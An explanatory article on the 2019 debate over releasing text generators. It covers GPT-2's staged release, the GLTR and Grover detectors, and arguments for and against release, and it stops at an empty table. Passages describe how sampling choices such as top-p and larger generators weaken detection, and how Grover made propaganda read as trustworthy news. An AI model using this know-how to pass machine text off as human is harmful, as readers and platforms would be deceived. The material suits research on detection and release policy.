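# Grover and the argument that releasing text generators aids detection

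## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, and GLTR detects its text (February to June 2019)

Grover is a language model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built in 2019 to write fake news articles and to detect them. They found that Grover detected its own articles better than other programs did, and argued from this that developers should release strong text generators to the public so that defenders could use them too. A generator is a language model used to write text, and a detector is a program that judges whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The dispute over releasing generators had begun in February 2019, when the AI company OpenAI announced a generator called GPT-2 but declined to publish the full version for fear of misuse. By the time Grover appeared in May, another group had built GLTR, a detector for GPT-2's text, without using the full model.

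### How a language model writes

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

To generate text, a program picks the next word, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the result. Training sets the model's probabilities for each possible next word, but the user chooses the rule for picking one, and that rule greatly affects the text.

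*Visual forensics to detect fake text*, an article from Harvard's engineering school, lists "have", "am" and "was" as the most likely words to follow "I". Suppose a model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over a thousand other words. Pure sampling picks each word with the probability the model gives it, so one draw in ten lands on a word that the model rates as very unlikely.

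Temperature sampling divides the model's raw scores by a number *t* before turning them into probabilities, and any *t* below 1 favours the words that were already likely. Setting *t* = 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, so the three leading words go to about 0.55, 0.31 and 0.14, while the thousand others together drop from 10% to about 0.003%. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely words. With *k* = 2, those are "have" and "am", at 0.57 and 0.43, and "was" can never appear. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to *p*. With *p* = 0.9, that set is all three leading words.

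*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p sampling because no fixed *k* suits every context. Hundreds of words are reasonable after some phrases, but only one or two after others. The paper also showed why text generators need to sample from a shortened list of words. GPT-2 repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over when it was used to search for the most probable continuation of a news story, and it produced nonsense about "Bolivian Cavalleros" when words were sampled from the full list. Most people who wanted readable text in 2019 therefore sampled only from the most probable words, and GLTR relies on this to detect generated text.

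### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) described GPT-2 as a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. OpenAI judged about half the samples on familiar topics such as Brexit to be reasonable. The best-known sample continued a made-up news item about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

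OpenAI published a technical paper, the sampling code and a much smaller version of GPT-2. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has them can run, study and retrain it. OpenAI feared the model would be used for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. It presented the decision as an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other laboratories could reproduce the work, but expected that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what should follow.

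In May OpenAI turned this into a policy of staged release, under which it would publish the model from the smallest version to the largest and study the effects after each one. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's account of the process, gives the sequence of releases.

| Month (2019) | Version released | Released with it |
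|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and sampling code |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, and a simple baseline detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of OpenAI's report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

Writing from early 2019 refers to the two smallest versions as 117M and 345M because OpenAI had miscounted their parameters.

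In May, OpenAI began sharing the two largest versions with selected research partners before releasing them publicly. Anyone could also study the full model's text in the sample outputs without having its weights. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. When it released the last version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. A survey by its partners at Cornell University had found that readers rated the 1.5-billion-parameter version's text barely more credible than the 774-million version's, at 6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale. By then OpenAI was offering the weights partly to help detection.

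### The first objections and defences

Within weeks of the announcement, the online magazine The Gradient published one essay for releasing GPT-2 and one against. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher, distinguished destructive technologies from deceptive ones. He argued that governments have to restrict nuclear weapons because knowing about them protects nobody from fallout, but that a deceptive technology loses most of its power once the public knows what it can do. Stalin's retouched photographs worked because few people knew photographs could be altered, while Photoshop has done little damage because everyone knows about it. Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous, since its unicorn story gives the animals one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI named a release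 date.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* that the greater danger was astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Someone had already flooded an American regulator with fake comments against net neutrality, and their near-identical wording had revealed that they were fake. A text generator could easily vary the wording. Public awareness is a weaker defence here than Zhang's comparison implies, since a reader who knows that some comments are fake still cannot tell which. It is also easier to be suspicious of photographs than of all writing, because people rely on writing for most of their communication. Zelikman conceded that a copy of GPT-2 would probably be online within months, and that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could build their own. He wanted OpenAI to give non-profit institutions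 access under contract.

Critics and defenders of OpenAI's decision held similar views on access for researchers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, took no side on whether to withhold the model but objected to how OpenAI had done it. A few journalists had tried the full model before the announcement, but independent researchers had not, so nobody outside the company could check the danger, which OpenAI had described only in a list of bullet points. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, the term means keeping a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. No manufacturer could repair society's vulnerability to GPT-2, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

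Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, came close to the later argument for releasing Grover in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after OpenAI's announcement. He estimated that a copy of GPT-2 would cost about 100,000 dollars: some 50,000 for a month on 80 graphics processors, doubled to allow for trial and error. That sum would stop hobbyists and small organisations, but not a foreign power that wanted to sway an election. The only practical defence he saw against such a campaign was to use the same tools to identify the disinformation and push back against it, and he expected this to work better if many people had the tools. He still could not say whether OpenAI should release the model, since release would also bring the malicious use forward.

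Howard gave no evidence that defenders needed the full model, and none existed in February. A weaker model might have worked just as well for them.

### How GLTR works

The first evidence came a month later, on 12 March, when MIT Technology Review's *An AI for generating fake news could also help detect it* (2019) described an experiment by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab and Harvard's language-processing group. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) set out the method in June. GLTR, short for Giant Language model Test Room, colours a text so that a human reader can judge it, and gives no verdict itself.

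The method rests on one assumption, that generators overuse likely words. A person writing about a subject regularly chooses a word that few would have guessed, often the very word that carries the information. A generator that samples from the top of its distribution seldom does. GLTR therefore takes a finished text, runs a language model over it from the beginning, and compares each word with what the model would have predicted at that point. It makes three measurements:

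- the probability that the model gave to the word that actually appears;
- the rank of that word in the model's list, where 1 is the likeliest;
- the entropy of the whole list, $-\sum_w p(w)\log p(w)$, which is low when the model is nearly certain of the next word and high when many words are plausible.

In the example above, "I have" gives a probability of 0.4 and a rank of 1. The entropy there is about 2.8 bits, compared with 10 bits if all 1,003 words were equally likely. Probability and rank show whether the writer chose a word near the top of the list. Entropy measures how uncertain the next word is in that context, and it tends to be low in generated text.

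Each word's colour shows its rank among the model's predictions. Words in the top 10 are green, those in the top 100 are yellow, those in the top 1,000 are red, and lower-ranked words are purple. Three histograms above the text summarise the measurements, and pointing at a word shows the model's five highest-ranked predictions for that position.

GLTR needs a language model to make the predictions, ideally the one that wrote the text. Gehrmann and colleagues did not have that model, so they used the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February, and, as an alternative, BERT, an open model from Google that fills in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. They hypothesized that a different model would work as long as the generator was also a large language model and sampled from the words it ranked most likely.

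Their main example was the unicorn story, which the full GPT-2 had written and the small GPT-2 analysed. Nearly every word in the generated part was green or yellow, very few were red, and none were purple. The entropy was often low. A *New York Times* article and a scientific abstract, run through the same model, had far more red and purple. On the tool's web page, Strobelt and Gehrmann remark that the story is very hard to recognise as machine-written by reading alone.

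OpenAI's use of top-*k* sampling for its showcase samples partly explains this result. If *k* is 40, the generator picks every word from its own top 40, so using the generator itself as the detector would colour the whole text green and yellow. The unicorn story also shows that a model less than a tenth of the generator's size ranks words similarly enough for the pattern to remain visible.

### How well it worked

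The unicorn story was only one sample, and OpenAI had picked it by hand, so Gehrmann and colleagues took 50 articles from each of six sources. Three sources were machine-written: the full GPT-2 at temperature 0.7, the full GPT-2 with top-k sampling at *k* = 40, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s automatic system for reports on local sport and elections. The human sources were children's books, the *New York Times*, and abstracts from *Nature* and *Science*. They trained simple classifiers on two machine sources and two human ones, tested them on the remaining pair, and repeated this for each combination, so no classifier was tested on a source used to train it.

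They scored the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen machine text as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human text. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| What the classifier used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Word counts alone | 0.63 ± 0.11 |
| Average word probability, small GPT-2 | 0.71 ± 0.25 |
| Average word probability, BERT | 0.70 ± 0.27 |
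| Share of words in each colour, small GPT-2 | 0.87 ± 0.07 |
| Share of words in each colour, BERT | 0.85 ± 0.09 |

GLTR's colours, which show how highly the model ranked each word, provide most of the evidence for telling human and machine text apart. When the small GPT-2 did the ranking, human texts used words from outside the top 100 about 2.4 times as often as machine texts did. Average probability did worse, and its results varied widely between pairs of sources. An AUC of 0.87 is good for such a crude method, but the classifier still puts a human and a machine text in the wrong order about one time in eight. The figure is also rough because it is based on 300 articles in all.

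In the test with readers, 35 student volunteers from a university course on language processing judged five texts without the colours and then five with them, under a 90-second limit. Each set had two texts from GPT-2, one from Heliograf and two from the *New York Times*. The students were right 54.2% of the time without the colours and 72.3% of the time with them. Without the colours, they accepted 56% of the texts as real when only 40% were, and Heliograf fooled them more often than GPT-2 did.

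The colours may not account for all of that gain. Students always saw them in the second round, after a short tutorial that showed human and generated text side by side, and no comparison group did a second round without them. Gehrmann and colleagues shuffled the texts between rounds, which rules out an easier second set but not the effect of practice. Instruction does seem to matter. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment by Daphne Ippolito and others in which paid online workers did no better than chance, while students who were first walked through several examples did much better. Those were different groups of people, though, so instruction may not explain the whole difference. The baseline in the GLTR study is also low, since a student who called every text fake would have scored 60%.

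Tests outside the laboratory soon showed GLTR's limits. Janelle Shane, who writes the blog AI Weirdness, obtained a sample from the full GPT-2, and GLTR marked it mostly green. It also rated Heliograf's articles as predictable. But product reviews from a generator that Facebook had trained on Amazon reviews looked human in GLTR, as did the barely coherent output of a small network that Shane had trained on fantasy-game biographies. Text can be surprising because a person had something to say or because a bad generator wrote gibberish, and GLTR's colours do not distinguish between the two. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that GLTR makes it much easier to flag a text as probably synthetic than to clear one as human.

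A better sampling rule is a more serious threat than a bad generator, because the forger gives up no quality. Holtzman and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model can predict a text easily. Human writing scored 12.38 under the second-largest GPT-2. The model's own text scored 6.88 with top-k sampling at *k* = 40, one of the two GPT-2 settings in GLTR's validation. With top-p sampling at *p* = 0.95 it scored 13.13, slightly less predictable than human writing, so on average the difference that GLTR looks for had disappeared. Some trace may remain, since top-p sampling never picks from the discarded tail, whereas Gehrmann and colleagues found that journalists use low-ranked words even where the model is nearly certain of the next one. They did not test top-p text. They considered an adversary who deliberately picks unlikely words and expected the writing to lose coherence,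 but top-p sampling gets close to human predictability without that loss.

### What GLTR meant for the release dispute

Both sides of the debate over release could cite GLTR. OpenAI's defenders could point out that it had recognised text from the 1.5-billion-parameter model while that model's weights were still private. They could argue that people trying to detect generated text didn't need the full generator, at least against the sampling methods of early 2019, and that staged release had given those people a head start because a detector was public eight months before the weights were.

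To the critics, GLTR existed because OpenAI had released a model and samples. Its main detection model was the small GPT-2, and it could not have run if OpenAI had published only a paper. Validating it also required samples of the full model's writing, which OpenAI had chosen to supply. The critics' point is weakened by the result with BERT, another company's model, which did almost as well and showed that detection did not depend on OpenAI's release in particular. But BERT was open too, so the point still partly holds. The evidence supports releasing some capable language model and many samples of the withheld model's output, which is much less than releasing the strongest generator. Strobelt and Gehrmann thought that access to the full model would probably strengthen the signal, but they could not measure by how much without its weights.

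## Grover writes fake news and detects it (May 2019)

GLTR's designers had tested it on text from other people's generators, but the Grover team built its own, which let the team measure how well detection works when the defender has the same model as the forger. In May 2019, in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues borrowed threat modelling from computer security, where defenders work out what an attacker could do before anyone does it. The threat was "neural fake news", their term for machine-written propaganda that imitates the style of real news.

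"Defending Against Neural Fake News" models the threat as a game between an adversary and a verifier. The adversary wants articles that spread widely or persuade people, and that look real to both readers and the verifier. The verifier has to sort the real articles from the fake ones. It has unlimited real news to learn from but few fakes by any particular adversary. For example, a platform can learn from the stories posted by an account it has closed, but a new account has posted few stories.

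An adversary seeking advertising money or political influence needs control over what the article says. GPT-2 users had little control beyond writing the opening. Because a human wrote that part of the article, it could also distort a test of detection.

### How Grover writes an article

Grover treats a news article as five fields: the website's domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. A generator that always wrote them in that order could write a body to fit a headline, but not the reverse. Learning every possible order would mean learning 5! = 120 orders.

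Zellers and colleagues gave each field its own start and end markers. The user fills in any of the fields, and the program puts them in the standard order and adds the start marker for the field the user wants written. Grover then writes until it produces that field's end marker. In training, the team split each article's fields at random into two groups and had the model predict one group, then the other. Five fields can be split in 2⁵ = 32 ways, so the model had 32 arrangements to learn. The team also left out each field 10% of the time, and everything except the body 35% of the time, so that Grover could work from incomplete information.

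The paper's example starts with the domain wired.com, the date 29 May 2019 and the headline "New Research Shows that Vaccines Cause Autism". Grover writes the body of an article about a supposed study at the University of California, Davis. From that body, it generates an author name, Justin Furillo. It then replaces the headline with a less blunt warning that vaccines might threaten a child's future more than parents realise.

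The technology news site GeekWire gave Grover the headline "Microsoft reportedly in talks to purchase Nintendo" and called the resulting article "eerily realistic". The article has the right tone and cites Bloomberg, but its details contradict each other. In one sentence Microsoft's shares rise by 4.6% and Nintendo's by 5.9%, and in the next both are up by more than 10%.

Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Grover-Base with 124 million parameters, Grover-Large with 355 million and Grover-Mega with 1.5 billion. No suitable collection of news articles with their metadata existed, so the team built one, called RealNews. The team collected articles from 5,000 news sites listed by Google News, using copies in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Removing duplicates left 120 gigabytes of articles. The team used articles from December 2016 to March 2019 for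 training and those from April 2019 for testing. Grover-Mega trained for two weeks on 256 cores of Google's machine-learning chips.

Grover predicted the April articles much better than GPT-2 did. The two smaller Grovers had perplexities more than 5 points lower than GPT-2 models of the same size, and Grover-Mega reached 8.7 when it had the metadata. GPT-2 had trained on web pages of all kinds, so Grover's advantage in predicting news is little evidence of how well it predicts other writing.

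### How readers rated the articles

Zellers and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 400 articles. A hundred came from reputable news sites and a hundred from propaganda sites. Grover-Mega wrote the other 200 from the metadata of both kinds of article, using top-p sampling at *p* = 0.96. Three workers scored each article from 1 to 3 for style, content and overall trustworthiness.

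The original propaganda scored 2.19 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewrites scored 2.42, a statistically significant difference. Grover's ordinary news, however, scored below human-written news. In one published example, Grover rewrote a Natural News article against water fluoridation in the style of the *Huffington Post*, and its trustworthiness score rose from 1.7 to 2.7.

The gain probably comes from style. The workers had to say whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, an anonymous referee suggested that Grover's propaganda might be written in the style of reputable newspapers. Propaganda sites may avoid that style because their readers do not expect it. The team replied, in a response that NeurIPS also published, that a separate question had covered content,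 and that workers found human and machine propaganda equally sensible. This fits the referee's explanation, since better content cannot account for the higher trust. The team also said it had kept propaganda sites out of Grover's training data, so Grover had learned to write only as ordinary news outlets do.

A propagandist would still welcome a tool that makes a weak article look respectable. But unlike the students in the GLTR study, the workers never had to say whether a person or a machine had written an article, and nobody measured whether the articles changed their beliefs.

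### Turning the generator into a detector

At each position in a text, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that summarises the words so far and that the model uses to calculate the probabilities of the next word. To make a detector, Zellers and colleagues added a special marker at the end of each article and took the hidden state there. A linear layer computed weighted sums of those numbers to produce scores for two labels, Human and Machine. The team then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 articles of each kind. Unlike GLTR, the detector learns from the examples which patterns matter and classifies each article itself.

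The detector started from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) made after 700,000 training steps. The generator was the version from step 800,000. The team wanted little overlap between the two, but conceded to a referee that overlap is hard to measure.

Grover produced the machine-written articles by writing new bodies for real news stories from April 2019, so the test was about who wrote an article, not whether it was true. The main objection in the NeurIPS meta-review was that the paper risked confusing "fake text" with "fake news". An automatic summary of a basketball game can be accurate, and a person can write lies. The paper also reported that Grover could tell human propaganda from human news with 98% accuracy, but that is a separate task.

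They scored the detectors in two ways. In the unpaired test, a detector is given one article and must label it. In the paired test, it is given a real article and a machine-written one with the same metadata, and must give the machine-written one the higher Machine score. The paired test is easier because the detector needs no fixed threshold for calling an article machine-written. It resembles the AUC used for GLTR, except that the two articles share their metadata. The unpaired test is closer to a platform's situation, since a platform rarely has a real article with the same metadata to compare with each suspicious one.

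### Results

For every pair of generator and detector, the team tried six values of *p* from 0.9 to 1. They used a separate set of articles to find the value that was hardest for the detector, and reported the accuracy at that value. The figures therefore apply to an adversary that has chosen its sampling setting well. A later revision of the paper changed some of the figures, and the last column gives the revised results for the largest generator.

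| Detector (parameters) | Against 124M Grover | Against 355M Grover | Against 1.5B Grover | Against 1.5B, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover-Mega (1.5B) | 99.8% | 98.5% | 92.0% | 91.6% |
| Grover-Large (355M) | 98.4% | 91.2% | 80.8% | 79.5% |
| BERT-Large (340M) | 97.5% | 75.9% | 73.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-2 (355M) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 70.1% | 70.1% |
| Grover-Base (124M) | 89.2% | 80.0% | 70.1% | 71.3% |

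These are unpaired accuracies, so guessing would score 50%. The abstract's well-known comparison, 92% for Grover against 73% for the best other model, comes from the conference version. In the revision, the best other model is GPT-2 at 70.1%, because BERT-Large's accuracy is five points lower than before.

That comparison favors Grover, because the winning detector had more than four times as many parameters as BERT-Large. Between models of about the same size, Grover-Large beat BERT-Large by 7.7 points, or 11.5 in the revision. The team tested no competing model with 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had not yet released its model of that size. Among the smallest models, BERT scored slightly higher than Grover-Base in the paired test against the largest generator, 80.0% to 77.5%.

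Detection depended heavily on the relative sizes of the detector and the generator. A Grover detector scored around 90% against a generator of its own size, more than 98% against a smaller one, and at most about 81% against a larger one. The score fell to about 70% when the generator had twelve times as many parameters. Size could also matter more than model family. BERT-Large detected Grover-Base's articles 97.5% of the time, while Grover-Base detected its own only 89.2% of the time.

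Even 92% accuracy would cause problems on a real platform, where most articles are genuine. Suppose 10 articles in 1,000 are machine-written and the detector is right 92% of the time on both kinds. It catches about 9 of the machine-written articles but also flags about 79 of the 990 real ones, so roughly nine in ten of the articles it flags are real. The team's project page, *Grover* (2019), warns that accuracy might fall in practice and that both kinds of error have serious consequences. The paper recommends keeping people involved in the decision.

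### When examples are scarce

A real verifier would seldom have 5,000 articles from a new adversary. Zellers and colleagues therefore tested an adversary using Grover-Mega with a value of *p* unknown to the verifier. They gave the detector only a few of the adversary's articles and filled the rest of the 5,000 with articles from a smaller Grover model. Accuracy was about 78% when the detector had between 16 and 256 Grover-Mega articles and the rest came from Grover-Large. Without the Grover-Large articles, accuracy stayed near 50%, no better than guessing.

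This result is useful to a defender, who can produce training material with a weaker model, but it does not show that the defender can do without the strong one. As the share of Grover-Mega's articles rose, accuracy approached 92%, which only the Grover-Mega detector had reached in the main test. The experiment therefore seems to have limited the supply of fake articles while still using the strongest model as the detector. With more than 5,000 examples, accuracy rose as high as 98%.

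### Why the detector works

The paper's explanation is that a forger faces two problems, and reducing one makes the other worse. Text drifts away from human writing if the generator samples from its full list of words, but if it samples only from the most likely words, the text lacks the unlikely ones that people occasionally use.

The drift comes from exposure bias. During training, a language model predicts the next word of a text that a person wrote. When it generates, it continues its own words. One odd choice creates a context unlike those in its training data, which makes another odd choice more likely. Zellers and colleagues measured Grover-Mega's perplexity at each position in an article. Text sampled from the full list was less predictable than human text, and the difference grew as the article went on. With *p* = 0.96, perplexity was lower and grew less.

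Researchers disagree about how much exposure bias matters. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue both human-written passages and its own. If errors build up, the model should do much better after human text, and the gap should widen as the passages get longer. For passages of 20 to 60 words, the quality and diversity scores differed by less than 1%, with little sign that the gap widened. Shuffling the words of the human passages had a larger effect, worsening one of the quality scores by around 6 to 10%. He and colleagues concluded that the field may have overestimated the problem.

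Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion with the smallest GPT-2 and texts of up to 512 tokens. If errors do not build up, a text of *T* words has a total error of *T*ε, where ε is the model's average error per word when it continues human text. In the worst case, the total approaches *T*²ε. The measured total grew almost with the square of the length. Sampling from the full list produced 39% more error than it would have without build-up. But Arora and colleagues used a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia as their standard of correct writing, so an "error" in their study is a departure from another model.

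The difference in length may explain part of the disagreement, and news articles are closer in length to Arora's texts than to He's. Drift can help detection even when it is too small to spoil the writing, because a classifier can use a statistical trace that no reader would notice.

The other half of the explanation concerns the words that top-p sampling cuts off. Suppose each word that a person writes has a probability *p* of falling within the generator's top-p set. The probability that all *n* words of an article do so is then

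$$P(\text{no word from the tail})=p^n$$

At *p* = 0.96, the chance that a person writes 100 words without using any from the tail is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. For 500 words, which would contain 20 tail words on average, the chance is about one in a billion. Grover never uses tail words at this setting, so a detector that knew exactly where the tail began could recognise a long Grover article almost with certainty.

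The formula assumes that people choose words with the same probabilities as the model, so that every word has the same 4% chance of coming from the tail. It also assumes that the top-p set contains exactly 96% of the probability. In practice the set often contains more, because it includes the word that takes the total past the threshold. If the model gives a single word a probability of 0.99, that word alone makes up the set. If the set contains 98% on average, the chance that 500 words all fall within it rises from roughly one in a billion to about one in 24,000. The biggest simplification is assuming that the detector has access to the generator's own probabilities. A different model ranks words differently, so some of the generator's likely words will fall in that model's tail.

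Zellers and colleagues use this last point to explain BERT's poorer results. Grover, unlike BERT, processes text only from left to right, as the generator did when it generated each word. Detection was hardest at values of *p* between about 0.92 and 0.98, where the drift and the missing tail were both hard to see. The hardest value of *p* was considerably lower for BERT-Large than for Grover-Large, which fits the idea that BERT has trouble locating the tail.

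The evidence for this account is indirect. One referee objected that the paper does not really explain how the detector distinguishes human from machine text when the generator uses a restricted list. A detector that used the tail as fully as the formula allows would score close to 100% on long articles. Grover scores 92%, so it cannot be using all of that information.

### Are the best generators the best detectors?

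According to GeekWire, Yejin Choi, who led the project, thought that the people with the best generator of fake news would also have the best detector. The project page's explanation is that a generator is most familiar with its own "habits, quirks, and traits". The table shows only that, among the models tested, the best detector of Grover-Mega's articles was a slightly earlier version of Grover-Mega. That detector shared the generator's architecture, size, training data and nearly all of its training, any of which could have helped.

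Some comparisons partly separate the effects of training on news and reading direction. GPT-2 and Grover-Large have the same architecture and size, but Grover-Large scored about 10 points higher against the largest generator. Training on news is the most likely reason, because the team adapted only the BERT detectors to news. BERT was also trained on RealNews but still did worse than Grover, which suggests that reading in the same direction as the generator helps. But BERT's extra training lasted 50,000 steps, compared with 700,000 for Grover, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reading direction either.

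Sharing the generator's weights may have helped too. Grover-Large's lead over BERT-Large was widest, at about 15 points, against the generator from its own training run. But it still led by about 8 points against the largest generator, with which it shared no weights, so shared weights cannot be the whole explanation, as the team told its referees. These leads are approximate because BERT-Large's figures changed between versions of the paper.

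The referee who had questioned the trust ratings thought the result showed only that "it takes a thief to catch a thief". If so, a GPT-2 trained on RealNews would detect its own articles better than Grover could. The team replied that it had tested the idea beyond Grover by training BERT on RealNews. But BERT was only a detector, and Grover had written all the machine articles in the main experiment. To tell whether Grover detected them well because it was a strong model or because it was the model that wrote them, the team would have needed a second generator of similar strength, with each model judging both its own articles and the other's.

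In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers reports that Grover flagged news articles by GPT-2 as fake with 96% accuracy, although it had not trained on any of them. This is good evidence that what Grover learned from its own articles also works on a generator with the same architecture but different training data. It is weaker evidence that Grover was the best model for detecting them, because the team gave no score for a GPT-2 detector on the same articles. The figure may also cover only the GPT-2 articles, in which case it doesn't measure how often Grover flagged human ones.

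## The case for release and the replies to it (June to November 2019)

The Grover team used its detection result to argue for releasing models like Grover. At the end of the paper, Zellers and colleagues concede that keeping such models private might seem safer, but warn that doing so would leave "little recourse against adversarial attacks". Zellers made the argument at greater length that summer in his essay for The Gradient. OpenAI replied with its own detection experiments, and some of the results contradicted Grover's.

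### The argument for release

Taken together, the paper and the essay argue as follows:

1. The best detector of a generator's text is the generator itself, fine-tuned for the task.
2. Defenders need the generator's weights to use it as a detector and to study how an attacker might use it.
3. Serious adversaries can cheaply train a generator of their own, so withholding one does not stop them.
4. Present generators are too weak to do much damage.
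5. Developers should therefore release strong generators, at least to researchers.

The estimate of an adversary's costs is based on Grover-Mega, which cost about $25,000 to train at $0.30 per core-hour. Collecting the news articles cost another $10,000. In his essay, Zellers gives the cost of training as $35,000, probably the sum of the two figures. He expected a well-funded adversary to ignore Grover's weights and train a much larger model.

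That would make Grover less harmful to release, but also less useful as a defence. Grover detectors scored at most about 81% against generators larger than themselves, so a defender with Grover-Mega could expect to do worse against the adversary Zellers feared most. He took this as a reason to start researching detection before such models appeared.

Zellers gave two reasons for thinking that existing generators were too weak to be dangerous. The first was that a news article runs to several paragraphs and draws on a lot of knowledge about the world, which gives a detector many chances to find a mistake. The second was that propaganda has to stay on message and needs a plausible headline, date and author, so directing the generator would take a lot of work.

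The point about length is weaker for short texts. Solaiman and colleagues found that their best detector needed about 70 words to pass 90% accuracy, and many of the fake comments that worried Zelikman would be shorter than that. The need for human labour also does little to deter propagandists who already pay people to write. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, a person picked the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. In one group of readers, 72% found those articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles.

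### How the team released Grover

Although the team argued for release, it at first published only the code and the two smaller models, and asked researchers to apply for Grover-Mega. By the time Zellers wrote his essay, more than 30 research teams had received it. He wrote that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired this approach. In MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised OpenAI's intention to release its model gradually but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

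Zellers was not satisfied with his own procedure either, because checking every applicant took a lot of time and his team had made up the rules by itself. Another group with a larger model could choose different rules. He wanted the research community to agree on norms that encouraged full reproducibility but discouraged people from publishing an attack before a defence existed. He tentatively proposed that researchers upload a potentially dangerous model to a public repository, where others could study the code of a smaller version and reviewers could vote on whether to release the weights.

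On 17 September 2019 the team dropped the application form and let anyone download Grover-Mega. It explained that the model was expensive to run and of little use outside research, especially since anyone could already try Grover online. Several other large language models had also come out since May. These are reasons to expect little harm from public release, but they do not show that it would improve detection. The researchers who had applied already had the weights.

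### A replica of GPT-2 built on Grover's code

In August, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a replica of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 while OpenAI was still withholding the original. They had no previous experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues confirm that they modified Grover's released code to train a model the way OpenAI had trained GPT-2, keeping most of Grover's training settings. They collected training text from links that Reddit users had upvoted, as OpenAI had done. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided, and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of their test datasets.

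They justified publishing their GPT-2 replica partly with Grover's result, arguing that large language models were the most effective way to counter generated text. They also argued that many others could make the same replica. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that withholding GPT-2 did more to slow research on countermeasures than to slow replication.

Gokaslan and Cohen were extending Grover's result to GPT-2, which the Grover team had not tested as a detector of its own text.

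The replica also complicates the claim that copying is so cheap that withholding a model is pointless. OpenAI had kept its training code private, but the students could reuse Grover's, so one team's release made another team's model easier to copy. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, call this kind of process an "access ratchet", because wider access to a technology is generally impossible to undo. Grover's code was not essential, though, since several groups had reproduced GPT-2 by August. Copies are also not always published. Solaiman and colleagues mention Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

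Whether release matters also depends on who the adversary is. Ovadya and Whittlestone distinguish research that produces a ready-made tool, which helps people with little skill or only a weak motive, from research that produces code or models, which helps people with some technical ability. They give the example of Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video. Three years after its invention, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which made harmful use much less likely. A spammer who can't train a model could gain a lot from a free generator, while a government that can spend $35,000 on one gains little.

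OpenAI made a similar distinction and expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or moderate skills and resources. It monitored forums where such people might plan misuse. Some of them discussed GPT-2 after the February announcement, but they seemed to understand little about machine learning, and the discussions had declined by mid-May. OpenAI concluded that the threat from these groups was less immediate than it had thought. This finding supports Zellers's view that the danger was limited in 2019, although OpenAI could not observe what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

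### OpenAI's detectors

In reply to the Grover paper, Solaiman and colleagues agreed that releasing generators helped defenders, but objected that release "enables misuse itself and defenses are not impenetrable". They also had evidence that the best detector does not have to be a generator.

Their simplest detector counted words and pairs of neighbouring words, gave more weight to those rare across the whole collection, and learned which ones indicated GPT-2's output. For comparison, they used the full GPT-2 to calculate the total probability of each text and flagged texts that passed a threshold. This second method is zero-shot detection, which means the model is not trained on examples of the text it must detect.

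The strongest detector was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT released in July 2019, after the Grover paper. Like BERT, it learns by filling in missing words, so it is not designed to write text. OpenAI used models with 125 million and 356 million parameters.

| Detector | Text to detect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
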